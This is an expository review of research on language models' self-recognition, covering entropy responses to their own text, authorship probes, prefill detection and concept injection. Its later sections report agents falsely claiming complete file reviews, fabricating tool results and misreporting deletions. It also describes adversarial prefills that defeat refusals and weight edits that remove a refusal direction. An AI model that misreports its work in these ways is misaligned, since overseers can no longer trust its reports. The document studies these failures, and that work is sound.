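They expressed surprise relative to what the model expected, as (S − H)/H. In the example above, this relative excess surprise is about −0.68 for the likely token and 6.1 for the unlikely one. The results approximately fit a straight line:

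(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β.

The slope, a, measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise. It was similar for the instruct model in a chat, the instruct model on web text and the base model on web text. The intercept, β, is the change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. It was close to zero on web text for both models and strongly negative in the chat.

Some made-up values show what the intercept does. If a is 0.2 and β is zero, entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.281 after the likely token and rises to 0.721 after the unlikely one. When the model draws its own tokens, these changes cancel out on average because it draws the likely token nine times as often. With a β of −0.3, the two entropies become 0.184 and 0.623, and the average falls to 0.228, so the model becomes more certain as it writes even though its tokens are no less surprising than it expected.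 Under the same values, the author who chose the unlikely token 40% of the time would raise the average to 0.359.

The intercept alone can't distinguish the model's text from anyone else's, since it applies equally to every token. The chat format may not be its only source. G. and Lindsey measured the chat condition only at the start of a reply, where the first word may determine much of what follows.

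Editing Llama's activations confirmed that the model uses its internal record of surprise. The researchers grouped activations by how surprising the latest token had been, averaged each group, and pushed new activations in the first half of the network towards one of these averages. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The activations also contain a readable record of entropy, but a similar edit to that record changed the output by only 0.04 nats in chats, across a range of 0.93, so this record apparently has little influence on the model's actual uncertainty.

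The link between surprise and entropy is already present in the base model, before post-training. When the base model generated text at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, its entropy fell as the text went on. Post-training seems to have built on this mechanism, but G. and Lindsey leave open how much of a model's advantage on its own text comes from it.

### Why predictable text would pass

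Surprise works somewhat like a comparator, because it measures how well an input agrees with the system's prediction. But low surprise is a poor sign of authorship, because another author's text can match the model's predictions better than the model's own text does. In the example, an author who always chose the likely token would produce an average surprise of 0.105, compared with 0.325 for the model's own choices.

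In the fitted line, the less surprising a token is, the lower the entropy that follows. Very predictable text from someone else should therefore make the model respond as it does to its own. Famous passages that the model has memorised also produce low entropy. In principle, a model could detect that someone else's text was too predictable, since its own text has an average excess surprise of zero when it samples from its unaltered probabilities, but detection would make the line slope the other way.

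The electric fish's prediction depends on a command the fish issued, but a language model predicts every token, whether or not the token is then sampled from that prediction. If a text matches the model's predictions, that shows the model could easily have written it, but not that it did.

### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Some models can also identify their own writing when asked. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, asked a small Llama model which of two texts it had written. It did well at first, but it was relying on length, because its texts were often longer than the alternatives. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could still tell its writing from people's but mostly not from other AI models'. When it saw one text at a time, it was right 52% to 66% of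 the time across four sets of human and model texts, compared with 50% for guessing. The base version of the model did no better than chance.

The researchers then looked for a direction in the activations that distinguished texts the model had correctly claimed as its own from texts it had correctly said it didn't write. Adding this direction in the middle layers could make the model claim every text in a test, and subtracting it could make the model deny every text, whoever wrote it. The model's choice also changed when they edited the activations only for the text it was judging, not for its answer. Adding the direction at the layer where it worked best had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it wasn't simply making the model agree. This is good evidence of a direction that controls claims of authorship, but the edits changed how many texts the model claimed without making its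 judgments more accurate.

Later studies got different results on how well models recognise their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models pick the author of a text from a list of all ten. They were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing, and about half of them never named themselves. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, models often associated high-quality text with these two families.

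*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the disagreement to the design of the tests. Across 21 models, recognition varied with the subject and was usually better when models could compare two texts than when they saw only one. Models also tended to claim whichever text they considered better. As a result, a strong model looks good at recognising its own text when the other author is weak, but worse than chance when the other author is stronger.

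To account for text quality, the researchers estimated how accurate each model would be against an author with the same rating from human voters. The estimates averaged 60% with two texts and 54% with one. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.1 was 72% with two texts. Quality therefore explains part of the models' ability to recognize their own text but not all of it, although the researchers did not control for length.

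Length may greatly affect whether a model appears to recognize its own text. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) gave five models short computer programs and asked whether they had written each one. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on a model's own programs and on others', was between 49% and 58%. When shown one program of each, GPT-5 picked its own over Grok 4 Fast's 82% of the time, but always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the shortest programs of the four models the researchers tested most fully, and it picked its own only about 30% of the time. Across all pairings, a model's success correlated at 0.93 with how often its own program was the longer one.

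The newest models are much better at recognising authors, at least for prose. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI model had written it, without offering a list. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did so for about 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 59%. These models recognise their own company's style, but they recognise the styles of its two largest competitors about as well. They are also very poor at naming the exact model. Fable 5.2 named it correctly for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

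### Familiar style, predictability or authorship

A model could recognise its own text because the style is familiar, because the text is easy to predict, or because the model represents itself as the author. These explanations can overlap, since a model may predict text in a familiar style well and use either the familiarity or the predictability to decide that it is the author.

Researchers usually measure predictability by perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise, so an average surprise of 0.325 gives a perplexity of 1.38. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, the model's answers correlated only weakly with perplexity, at 0.16 or less. The model would usually have done better by claiming the text with lower perplexity as its own, so it evidently wasn't using perplexity well.

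*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compared perplexity with a probe of the model's activations on short news summaries written either by the model or by people, where guessing would score 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B, both methods scored at least 99% when the model also processed the prompt that had led to the summary. Without the prompt, perplexity fell to 48% while the probe stayed at 99%. The activations therefore contain information about the source that perplexity does not capture. However, all the other texts were by people, so the probe may have detected AI writing in general rather than this model's in particular.

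Llama-3.1-70B also does not claim authorship of all low-perplexity text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports that the model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own one-sentence news summaries, but close to zero to having written famous passages that it had memorised and could predict easily. Predictability could still contribute if the model compares possible authors, since Shakespeare is far more likely than the model to be the source of his own lines.

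The same experiments give good evidence that the model judges authorship by style. When the researcher told the model to write summaries as a pirate and then asked it, in its ordinary assistant role, who had written them, it gave a probability of only 0.05 that it had. For summaries it had written as a librarian, the figure was 0.89. The probability was about as high for summaries by its base version as for its own. If the model had relied on a record of which texts it had produced, it would have given a high probability for the pirate summaries too, whereas a sense of how the assistant usually writes explains all of these answers.

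But the entropy advantage doesn't depend on the assistant's usual voice. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to answer as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own answers. So the network responds distinctively even to text that it denies writing when it acts as the assistant. Models' reports that an answer was prefilled also rely on something other than the surprise signal, so responding to its own text with low entropy and explicitly claiming authorship are different abilities, even in the same model.

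Training can make a model claim text in another model's style as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text that Qwen 3.0 30B had written. When it later ranked answers from several models, it placed Qwen's 1.14 positions higher on average than it had before the training. The model learned which texts to claim from its training examples, and it didn't need to have written any of them.

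Barkhordar and Thapa tested the role of style by removing comments, type labels and distinctive variable names from the programs. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to about chance, and the other two followed a remaining difference in length. A classifier trained on the code could still separate most of the pairs, so the programs retained evidence of who wrote them that the models did not use when asked.

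A model's activations can also contain information about authorship that its answers don't reflect. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Surgery* that three models' activations differed between their own and others' text, though the models answered yes-or-no questions about authorship correctly only 39% to 49% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 88% when a program worked out the author from the activations and pushed the model towards the right answer. Because the program made the decision, the higher accuracy measures how much information about authorship the activations contain, not how well the model can use it.

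*Represented but misread* (2026) tested models that had to say whether a person or an AI had written a text. In six of 17 tests, moving a model's activations along a probe's authorship direction affected the answer more than control edits did. In all six, moving them towards "AI" made the model answer "human" more often. None of these results would be significant alone after a correction for the number of tests, but their agreement suggests that a model can have real information about a text's source and use it backwards.

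*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models grading answers favoured their own even among the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity. This suggests that low perplexity is not the only reason models rate their own text highly. The measured ratio, where 1 means no bias, was 1.48 on a coding test but only 1.03 on a medical one. The bias was greater for answers that the models recognised as their own, particularly on the coding test.

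*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming the author can change the grade a model gives, even when the text is identical. Style and perplexity cannot explain that change, so some models must process "mine" and "someone else's" differently when the prompt tells them who wrote the text. When the researchers removed the labels and stylistic clues, leaving only the models' choices between options, they found no significant preference for a model's own choices after accounting for quality and how strictly each model graded.

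Self-preference is also an unreliable sign of self-recognition because a poor judge may prefer its own wrong answer for the same reason it gave that answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared 37,448 pairs of answers with a control group designed to account for such mistakes. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control level, mostly in language understanding, instruction following and translation.

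## Whether language models compare what they wrote with what they intended

A model that recognises its own writing by style can be fooled by a good imitation. It could do better by checking whether the text matches what it had been about to write. Researchers test for this check with prefills, which are text the model didn't choose, placed in its own turn under the assistant label. The model can't use the label to tell that the text isn't its own, and if the prefill is a single word, it can learn almost nothing from the style.

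Suppose a user asks a model which word comes to mind when it reads a certain sentence, and someone forces the reply to be "bread". The user then asks whether the model meant to say that. The model could reread the sentence and recompute what it would have said, or it could use the prediction of its next word that it had already computed before the reply began. Researchers call this earlier prediction the model's intention, and the key-value cache keeps traces of it that later steps can read.

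Normally the two strategies give the same answer, because neither the sentence nor the network has changed. To tell which one a model is using, a researcher has to change the stored state while leaving the text alone. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the stored state.

### Making a model accept a forced word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. His method, concept injection, adds a pattern that represents a concept to the model's activations. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

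v = h(bread) − average h(other words).

The injection then changes the activations h to

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength.

In the experiment, the model read a sentence and had to say the word that came to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be an unrelated word and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered that it was an accident. He then repeated the test but injected the concept of the forced word while the model read the sentence. When he injected it slightly over halfway through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. It also made up reasons why the word had come to mind, though in one case the reason was so odd that the model backed away from it.

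The reduction remained when Lindsey compared it with the effect of injecting a random concept, so a general disturbance doesn't explain it. The matching concept also had to be present before the forced word appeared. When he injected it into the question that followed the word, the model still disowned the word. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one.

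Bayes' rule explains why planting a concept should affect a model's judgment of whether it wrote a word. Suppose a researcher picks forced words at random from a list of 50, so each has a 2% chance of being picked. If the model would have said "bread" once in 10,000 times, the researcher was 200 times as likely as the model to choose it. If the planted concept changes the stored state to imply that the model would have said "bread" 40% of the time, the model appears 20 times as likely as the researcher to choose it. A model that judged authorship well from its stored state would therefore mistake the forced word for its own.

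People also defend choices they never made. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose a face and then received a different one. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for choosing the face they had received.

Lindsey's result could also mean that the injection changed what the model took the sentence to be about, rather than what it had planned to say. If the stored version of the sentence seems to concern bread, then "bread" is a sensible answer even for a model that works out its answer afresh. Lindsey took his patterns from moments when the model was about to talk about the word, which makes them more like plans to speak. But he also describes a spectrum between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished intention. His experiment shows that Opus 4.1 uses something beyond the raw text, but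 not how close that is to a plan.

### Injected concepts and the text on the page

A simpler possibility is that the injection makes the model see the word "bread" in the sentence. Lindsey tested this by injecting an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, then asking it either to say what word it thought about while reading or to repeat the sentence. For the first task, a second model matched the reply to one of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the second, only an exact copy counted.

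All the models did well above chance at getting both the injected concept and the text right, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Injecting a concept therefore doesn't necessarily overwrite the text. The result depends on the prompt's wording, since the Opus models did much worse when "Answer immediately" was removed.

Lindsey doesn't find this ability very surprising. The words of the sentence and more abstract content may occupy different layers or different directions in the activations, and each instruction may activate the attention heads that read one or the other. For Opus 4.1, injections worked best about two thirds of the way through the network in this test, but at a different depth in the forced-word test. The model probably uses different mechanisms to report an injected concept and to check a forced word.

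Models can sometimes notice the injection itself. When Lindsey explained the procedure and asked Opus 4.1 whether it detected an injected thought, it said yes and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. It never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar ability in an open-weight model, Qwen-32B, even when the researchers injected the concept only during the first turn and asked about it later, when the only trace of the injection was in the cache. Llama-70B's accuracy on the same test was 75.2%, but it fell to 37.9% when the prompt included a document about introspection.

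Models in such tests may be reacting to something unusual rather than detecting an injection specifically. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often called these trials injections too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

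An injection also leaves traces that are easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a pattern into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. The base model was right 89.6% of the time when they injected the pattern at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they injected it a few layers later. For first-layer injections, a probe on the final token reached 99.1%. Even before the network was trained, a probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The architecture alone spreads some information about where the injection was, so a correct answer doesn't require a general ability to inspect internal states.

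The forced-word experiment is less open to these objections. Detecting something unusual would not explain why a model accepts the forced word as its own, and a random injected concept is at least as unusual as a matching one. The effect occurs only when the injected concept matches the word.

### Replacing a stored topic

G. and Lindsey looked for stored intentions that arise without an injection. They gave a model open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. In all eight subjects they tried, the instruct model's answers stayed within a few topics, while the base model's varied more. The instruct model had largely settled on a topic before writing its first word.

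A model's intention is more useful for recognising a prefill when the model strongly favours one answer. Suppose a model would choose pizza 90% of the time, and a prefill names one of 20 foods at random. If the model treated every answer except pizza as prefilled, it would be right about 90% of its own answers and 95% of the prefills. If it were equally likely to choose any of the 20 foods, it could not use its intention to tell whether it had chosen the food itself.

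When G. and Lindsey prefilled the reply with "Haggis is", the instruct model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open request than after a request to describe haggis. This held in every subject. The pattern reversed in the base model, so the openness of the request can't be the whole explanation. The result fits a conflict between the prefill and a topic the instruct model had already chosen.

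The researchers then asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a request and afterwards report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. They paired each open request with a specific request, such as "Describe haggis", that had the same number of tokens. This let them replace the cached keys and values for one request with those for the other without changing the words in the context.

Replacing the cache could produce errors in both directions. In one version, the model answered the open request freely and correctly reported no prefill. With the cache from the haggis request in place, it reported a prefill that had never happened. G. and Lindsey produced this false alarm in all eight subjects, although in three of them replacing the cache at the very start of the answer didn't work.

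In the other version, they prefilled an answer about haggis after the open request. They used five topics in which the model reliably noticed short prefills, giving "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. With the cache from the haggis request, the probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

The replacement worked even when the researchers waited until the answer was complete and the model was about to assess it. The model had already processed the whole answer with the original cache, and those activations did not change. Any comparison it made while processing the answer therefore did not determine its assessment. The model must have attended to the request when it made the assessment.

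This also suggests that the verdict doesn't come from the surprise signal that affects entropy. G. and Lindsey tested the point directly. At each layer, they calculated how the new cache changed the output of attention and split the change into two parts:

δ = δ(surprise) + δ(rest).

The first part lies along the directions that represent surprise and entropy, and the second contains everything else. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the second had the same effect as replacing the whole cache. At least in this Llama model, the implicit response to its own text therefore relies on different information than the explicit report of a prefill.

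It is less clear that the replaced information was an intention. The cache for "Describe haggis" contains the request as well as any plan for answering it. A model could use the request alone to detect that an answer about pizza was wrong, without any record of its plan. The unedited trials offer some evidence against this reading, because haggis is a good answer to the open request and the model still reported a prefill. It must have had some indication that it would have chosen another food, but it could have computed this afresh instead of retrieving an earlier plan.

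Lindsey's injections avoid part of this problem because they add one concept and leave the rest of the stored request in place. But he used Claude models and single words, so his result doesn't establish what information Llama used. A more precise test would replace only the topic Llama had chosen and keep its record of an open request.

### How often models detect a prefill

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models detect prefills. They asked harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its text.

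Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, distinguished its own text from prefills with a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%, depending on where the text was. It never mistook its own untouched text for a prefill, so its accuracy on that text was 100%. A balanced accuracy of 68% therefore means that it detected only about 35% of the prefills, since (0.35 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.68. At the lower end, it detected 9%.

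Detection depended heavily on how the researchers asked about prefills. With the most helpful instructions they tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the prefills in its reasoning. Models detected more prefills when they could reason before answering and when the instructions described in detail how a prefill works. Warning models in advance also helped, but it made them more often deny writing text that was their own.

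Models often detected a prefill but went along with it, or resisted one they hadn't identified. Wang and colleagues counted a model as resisting if its final answer moved away from the position in the prefill. When the inserted text was at the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 identified it but went along with it in 28% of trials, and resisted without identifying it in 12%. For text in an earlier turn, the figures were 4% and 28%, and for text in its reasoning, 11% and 25%. Across all the models, detection accuracy was almost uncorrelated with resistance (0.08).

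A model can resist text without knowing where the text came from. For example, a model that prefers indie games may return to that answer regardless of who praised blockbusters. The results fit this explanation. The odds that a model resisted text were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text opposed its preference as when the text agreed with it. The effect on detection was much smaller, with odds 1.7 to 3.7 times as high in the three models where it was clear. If detection came mainly from comparing the text with an intended answer, this effect should have been larger.

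Style mattered more for detection. When Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models identified it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed. Text that imitated the model's own replies was harder to detect.

Some cues were unrelated to the writing. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason to think the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed how often it disowned the messages. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything in that test, including most of its own successful work.

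These cues may explain why no model was good at every test. Opus 4.5 identified its own programming transcripts well but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. To remove such differences, the researchers also replaced single assistant messages in fixed conversations. Opus 4.6 did best, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers merely asked models to continue these conversations, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replaced messages.

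### Harmful replies and the wording of the question

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open-weight models Lindsey's question about replies to harmful requests. When a prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended the prefilled reply 25.3% of the time on average.

A model that apologised for everything would claim no prefilled replies, so that figure alone doesn't measure recognition. The researchers also measured how often each model claimed its ordinary replies, and subtracted the rate for prefilled ones. The best model, Qwen3-14B, claimed about 87% of ordinary replies and 13% of prefilled ones, a gap of 74 percentage points. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had little or no gap, and some claimed prefilled replies more often than ordinary ones.

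The question was also somewhat unfair, because someone else had written only the opening of each prefilled reply and the model had written the rest. A model that claimed to have intended the reply was therefore partly right.

When the researchers instead asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", Qwen3-14B and two other Qwen models denied tampering almost every time, whether or not there had been any, so their gap was zero. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B still had gaps of 24 and 27 points. Training models to answer the intention question correctly widened the gap on that question for every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but it didn't help with the tampering question. If the models were consulting a general record of what they had intended, the two questions should have given more similar results.

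The models often seem to have judged whether the reply was harmful. When disowning replies, Llama models most often cited their policies, and Gemma models a failure of their safety systems. Nguyen and colleagues then edited the weights of six models to remove an activation direction associated with refusing requests. The gap between ordinary and prefilled replies fell to within 6 points of zero in all six. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in four of them, so the refusal direction isn't the only one that affects the gap. The evidence is clearest for Gemma-3-27B, where removing the refusal direction left a gap of 2.4 points and removing random directions left an average of 17.6.

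Harmless prefills are a more direct test, because a model that compares a reply with its intention should disown any text unrelated to the user's request, harmful or not. The Qwen models did not, as their gap with harmless, unrelated prefills was within 1 point of zero. The two Gemma models' gap was at least as large with these prefills as with harmful ones, so their reports depend on something besides harm. The source of a correct report evidently differs between model families.

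### When nobody asks

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) had 19 open-weight models answer simple questions and replaced each "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as the models wrote. These swaps should be easy to notice, since each came mid-sentence, just after the model had predicted a different word. The models' average surprise over the next few tokens was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in normal answers. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been replaced.

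In some replies, the models took responsibility for the word. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen2.5-72B apologised for its mistake. In other replies, the models blamed a typing error in the user's question.

How much surprise rose didn't predict which models would comment. Surprise rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on the odd word in 13% of replies. It rose a third as much in Qwen2.5-14B, which remarked on the word in 46%. This agrees with G. and Lindsey's finding that surprise and explicit reports are separate. However, most of the replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and Cetoli never asked the models what had happened. The experiment therefore measures unprompted remarks, and some of the models might have answered a direct question correctly.

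### How close this comes to an efference copy

Like an efference copy, a stored intention is an internal signal that exists before the result and is separate from it. Lindsey speculates that an attention head could compare the two by using the word that appeared as its query and the intended word as its key. A strong match would indicate that the model had meant to say the word. Nobody has yet identified such a head in these experiments.

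The electric fish makes its comparison with every pulse, and this changes what it senses. Llama decides its verdict by comparing the text with what may be its own plans, but it does this only when it has to give a verdict. The surprise signal is more like the fish's comparison in that it operates at every token. It covers text by any author, but G. and Lindsey found that the activations represent surprise along almost perpendicular directions for text the model wrote and text another model wrote.

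A late comparison doesn't by itself disqualify the stored state as an efference copy, because a nervous system could also keep a copy of a command and consult it afterwards, much as Held proposed. The more serious difference is that an efference copy comes from a command the motor system has issued, whereas a language model's intention forms before a word has been chosen. Software outside the network then either samples from the model's predictions or inserts a prefill. The intention is the same in both cases, so it doesn't indicate which one happened.

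This limits any such comparison. If a model usually picks pizza but the sampling software draws haggis, the context is identical to one where somebody prefilled haggis, so the model has to treat the two alike. A prefill that matches the intention will also pass as the model's own. People have more evidence to use. When a device lifted people's fingers at about the moment they would have lifted them, they almost never said the movement was their own.

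Wegner and Wheatley's account of human agency is a closer match, since a thought planted beforehand can lead people to feel responsible for a movement they didn't make. Similarly, when Lindsey planted a concept before a forced word, the model accepted the word as its own. To have something closer to an efference copy, a model would need a signal that a token was sampled from its own predictions. One way to provide this signal would be to give each token two versions, one for text the model reads and one for text it writes, an approach Ortega and colleagues considered for a different purpose.

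## Whether language models remember what they did and what they were told

A language model with no signal that marks its own tokens has to work out from the conversation what it did earlier. People have a similar problem with memory. Someone may remember the idea of a seaside holiday but be unsure whether a friend suggested it or they thought of it themselves. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell whether a memory came from perception or imagination.

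*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) describes the leading theory, in which people judge the source of a memory from features such as its sensory detail, the time and place it seems to belong to, the feelings that go with it, and traces of the thinking that produced it. Memories of real events usually have more sensory detail, while imagined ones have more traces of thinking. People make mistakes when real and imagined memories have similar features. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh, participants alternated between solving word puzzles themselves and copying material from an experimenter, and later misjudged the source of much of it. Amateur programmers often mistake code they copied for their own.

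### Words a model copied and words it made up

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a human test that uses pairs of related words. People who take such tests tend to misremember words they imagined as words they saw. The researchers tested four versions of Gemma 3, along with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. In each trial, the model received a first word and either a second word to copy or a blank to fill with a word of its own. It then had to say whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own). The model wrote the second word in its own turn in both cases, so it couldn't use the role label on its reply to work out the answer.

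In the first experiment, the question came immediately after the word. Every model identified all of its own words, but a model that always answered "internal" would have done so too. Results for supplied words varied more. Llama 3.3 70B identified 94.4% of them when it did the whole trial in one reply, and all of them when the trial took four turns. Gemma 3 12B identified only 47.9% in the four-turn version. Ranjan and colleagues compare this to chance, but the model's balanced accuracy was about 74% because it identified all of its own words.

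Some of the errors began with misreading. In the one-reply version, Gemma 3 12B replaced the supplied word with a different one in 63.2% of trials, which arguably makes "internal" the right answer in those trials. It identified the source of all 53 words that it copied correctly. In the four-turn version, it miscopied 10.4% of the words but identified the source of only 53.5% of the rest, so misreading can't explain those errors.

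In the second experiment, the model worked through a block of 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions. It then saw the first word of a pair and had to identify where the second had come from. Average accuracy fell to 47.6% for the models' own words and 66.4% for supplied ones.

These averages combine runs with and without feedback. Without feedback, the models correctly identified 38.5% of their own words and 76.3% of the supplied ones. Most of this difference came from a preference for answering "external", which the models did for 61.5% of their own words, although the pattern looks like the human tendency to remember imagined words as real. In 376 of 400 runs without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B called all of its own words external.

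A standard measure separates discrimination from such preferences:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The score d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is how often the model calls its own words internal, F is how often it calls supplied words internal, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A model that answers "internal" 20% of the time for both kinds of word has a d′ of 0, which is no better than guessing. A model that answers "internal" for 84% of its own words and 16% of supplied ones has a d′ of about 2. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0, but Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.01 after the short block and 1.62 after the long one.

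Telling the models whether they had been right nearly closed the gap in accuracy between their own words (56.7%) and supplied ones (56.5%). The effect varied widely between models. After the short block, Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, which means it could distinguish the sources but tended to swap them. Llama's rose to 2.28, but it became more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Feedback also made the models miscopy more words.

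### Why having the record isn't enough

Ranjan and colleagues interpret the results using the human theory, suggesting that supplied words have richer features to judge by after a delay. The low d′ scores make this doubtful, because most models barely distinguished the two kinds of word. People make more errors of this kind with closely related words, probably because these come to mind with little effort, but the models made slightly fewer errors on pairs they rated as more related.

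The models also didn't need to remember in the human sense, because the pairs were earlier in the same conversation. To answer correctly, a model had to find the pair and check whether the user's message contained a second word or a blank. Accuracy on supplied words fell from 76.3% to 56.5%, even though the feedback after a supplied word labeled the trial "perceived", which should have made the task easier.

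A record in the context is useful only if attention retrieves the right part and the model connects it to the question. The question was awkwardly worded, so some models may not have understood what to look for. The researchers also left the context length limit at the software's default, so if a long run exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have been dropped. All six models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

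### Reports of actions that never happened

Agents that use tools have a more detailed record, because the context contains their commands and the results. But a command can fail. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a command to turn off the lights that works 90% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that always assumed success would usually be right about a single command, but over ten commands with independent failures, it would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of being wrong at least once.

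Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, describe an agent that had to message two colleagues about their passwords. It tried to switch from the first colleague's chat to the second's, but the click failed. Although the screen still showed the first chat, the agent sent the second colleague's password to the first. It had treated the expected effect of its click as the actual result.

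The software that runs an agent can encourage this mistake. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found made-up tool use in between 0% and 42.5% of the runs in which a model gave a wrong answer, depending on which of 13 models was tested. Among the proprietary models, 469 of the failed runs contained no tool call. In 462 of these, the model had written a command together with a final answer that gave the result it predicted, and the software accepted the answer without running the command.

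Models also make up results when a tool runs but returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances with a tool that always failed. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a false account of what had happened. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, 45.3% of the answers were false. Across all types of failure, the rate was 14.1%. It fell to 0.87% when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. The model could evidently recognise most failures, but often didn't use that information unless the prompt asked for it.

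Agents also report work they never started. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with the record of which files they had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

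The files were small enough to fit in every model's context, so a lack of space doesn't explain the false claims. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards reports that look complete, because the people or programs grading them can't always check the work. If so, a model might have an accurate record of what it did and still misreport it. The researchers chose not to question the agents afterwards, so the results don't show how many agents could have listed the files they had opened.

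Individual cases have the same ambiguity. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to add and remove songs on a Spotify playlist. It added the songs but abandoned the removals, then reported only the additions. Both reports were misleading about what the agent had done, but neither attributed an action to the wrong party.

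### Who made the change

An agent has to notice a change before it can attribute that change to anyone. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tested agents in environments whose rules changed partway through. In 36.3% of the eligible episodes, the agent gave exactly the same description of the environment before and after the change. For GPT-6-Luna, the figure was 65.6%.

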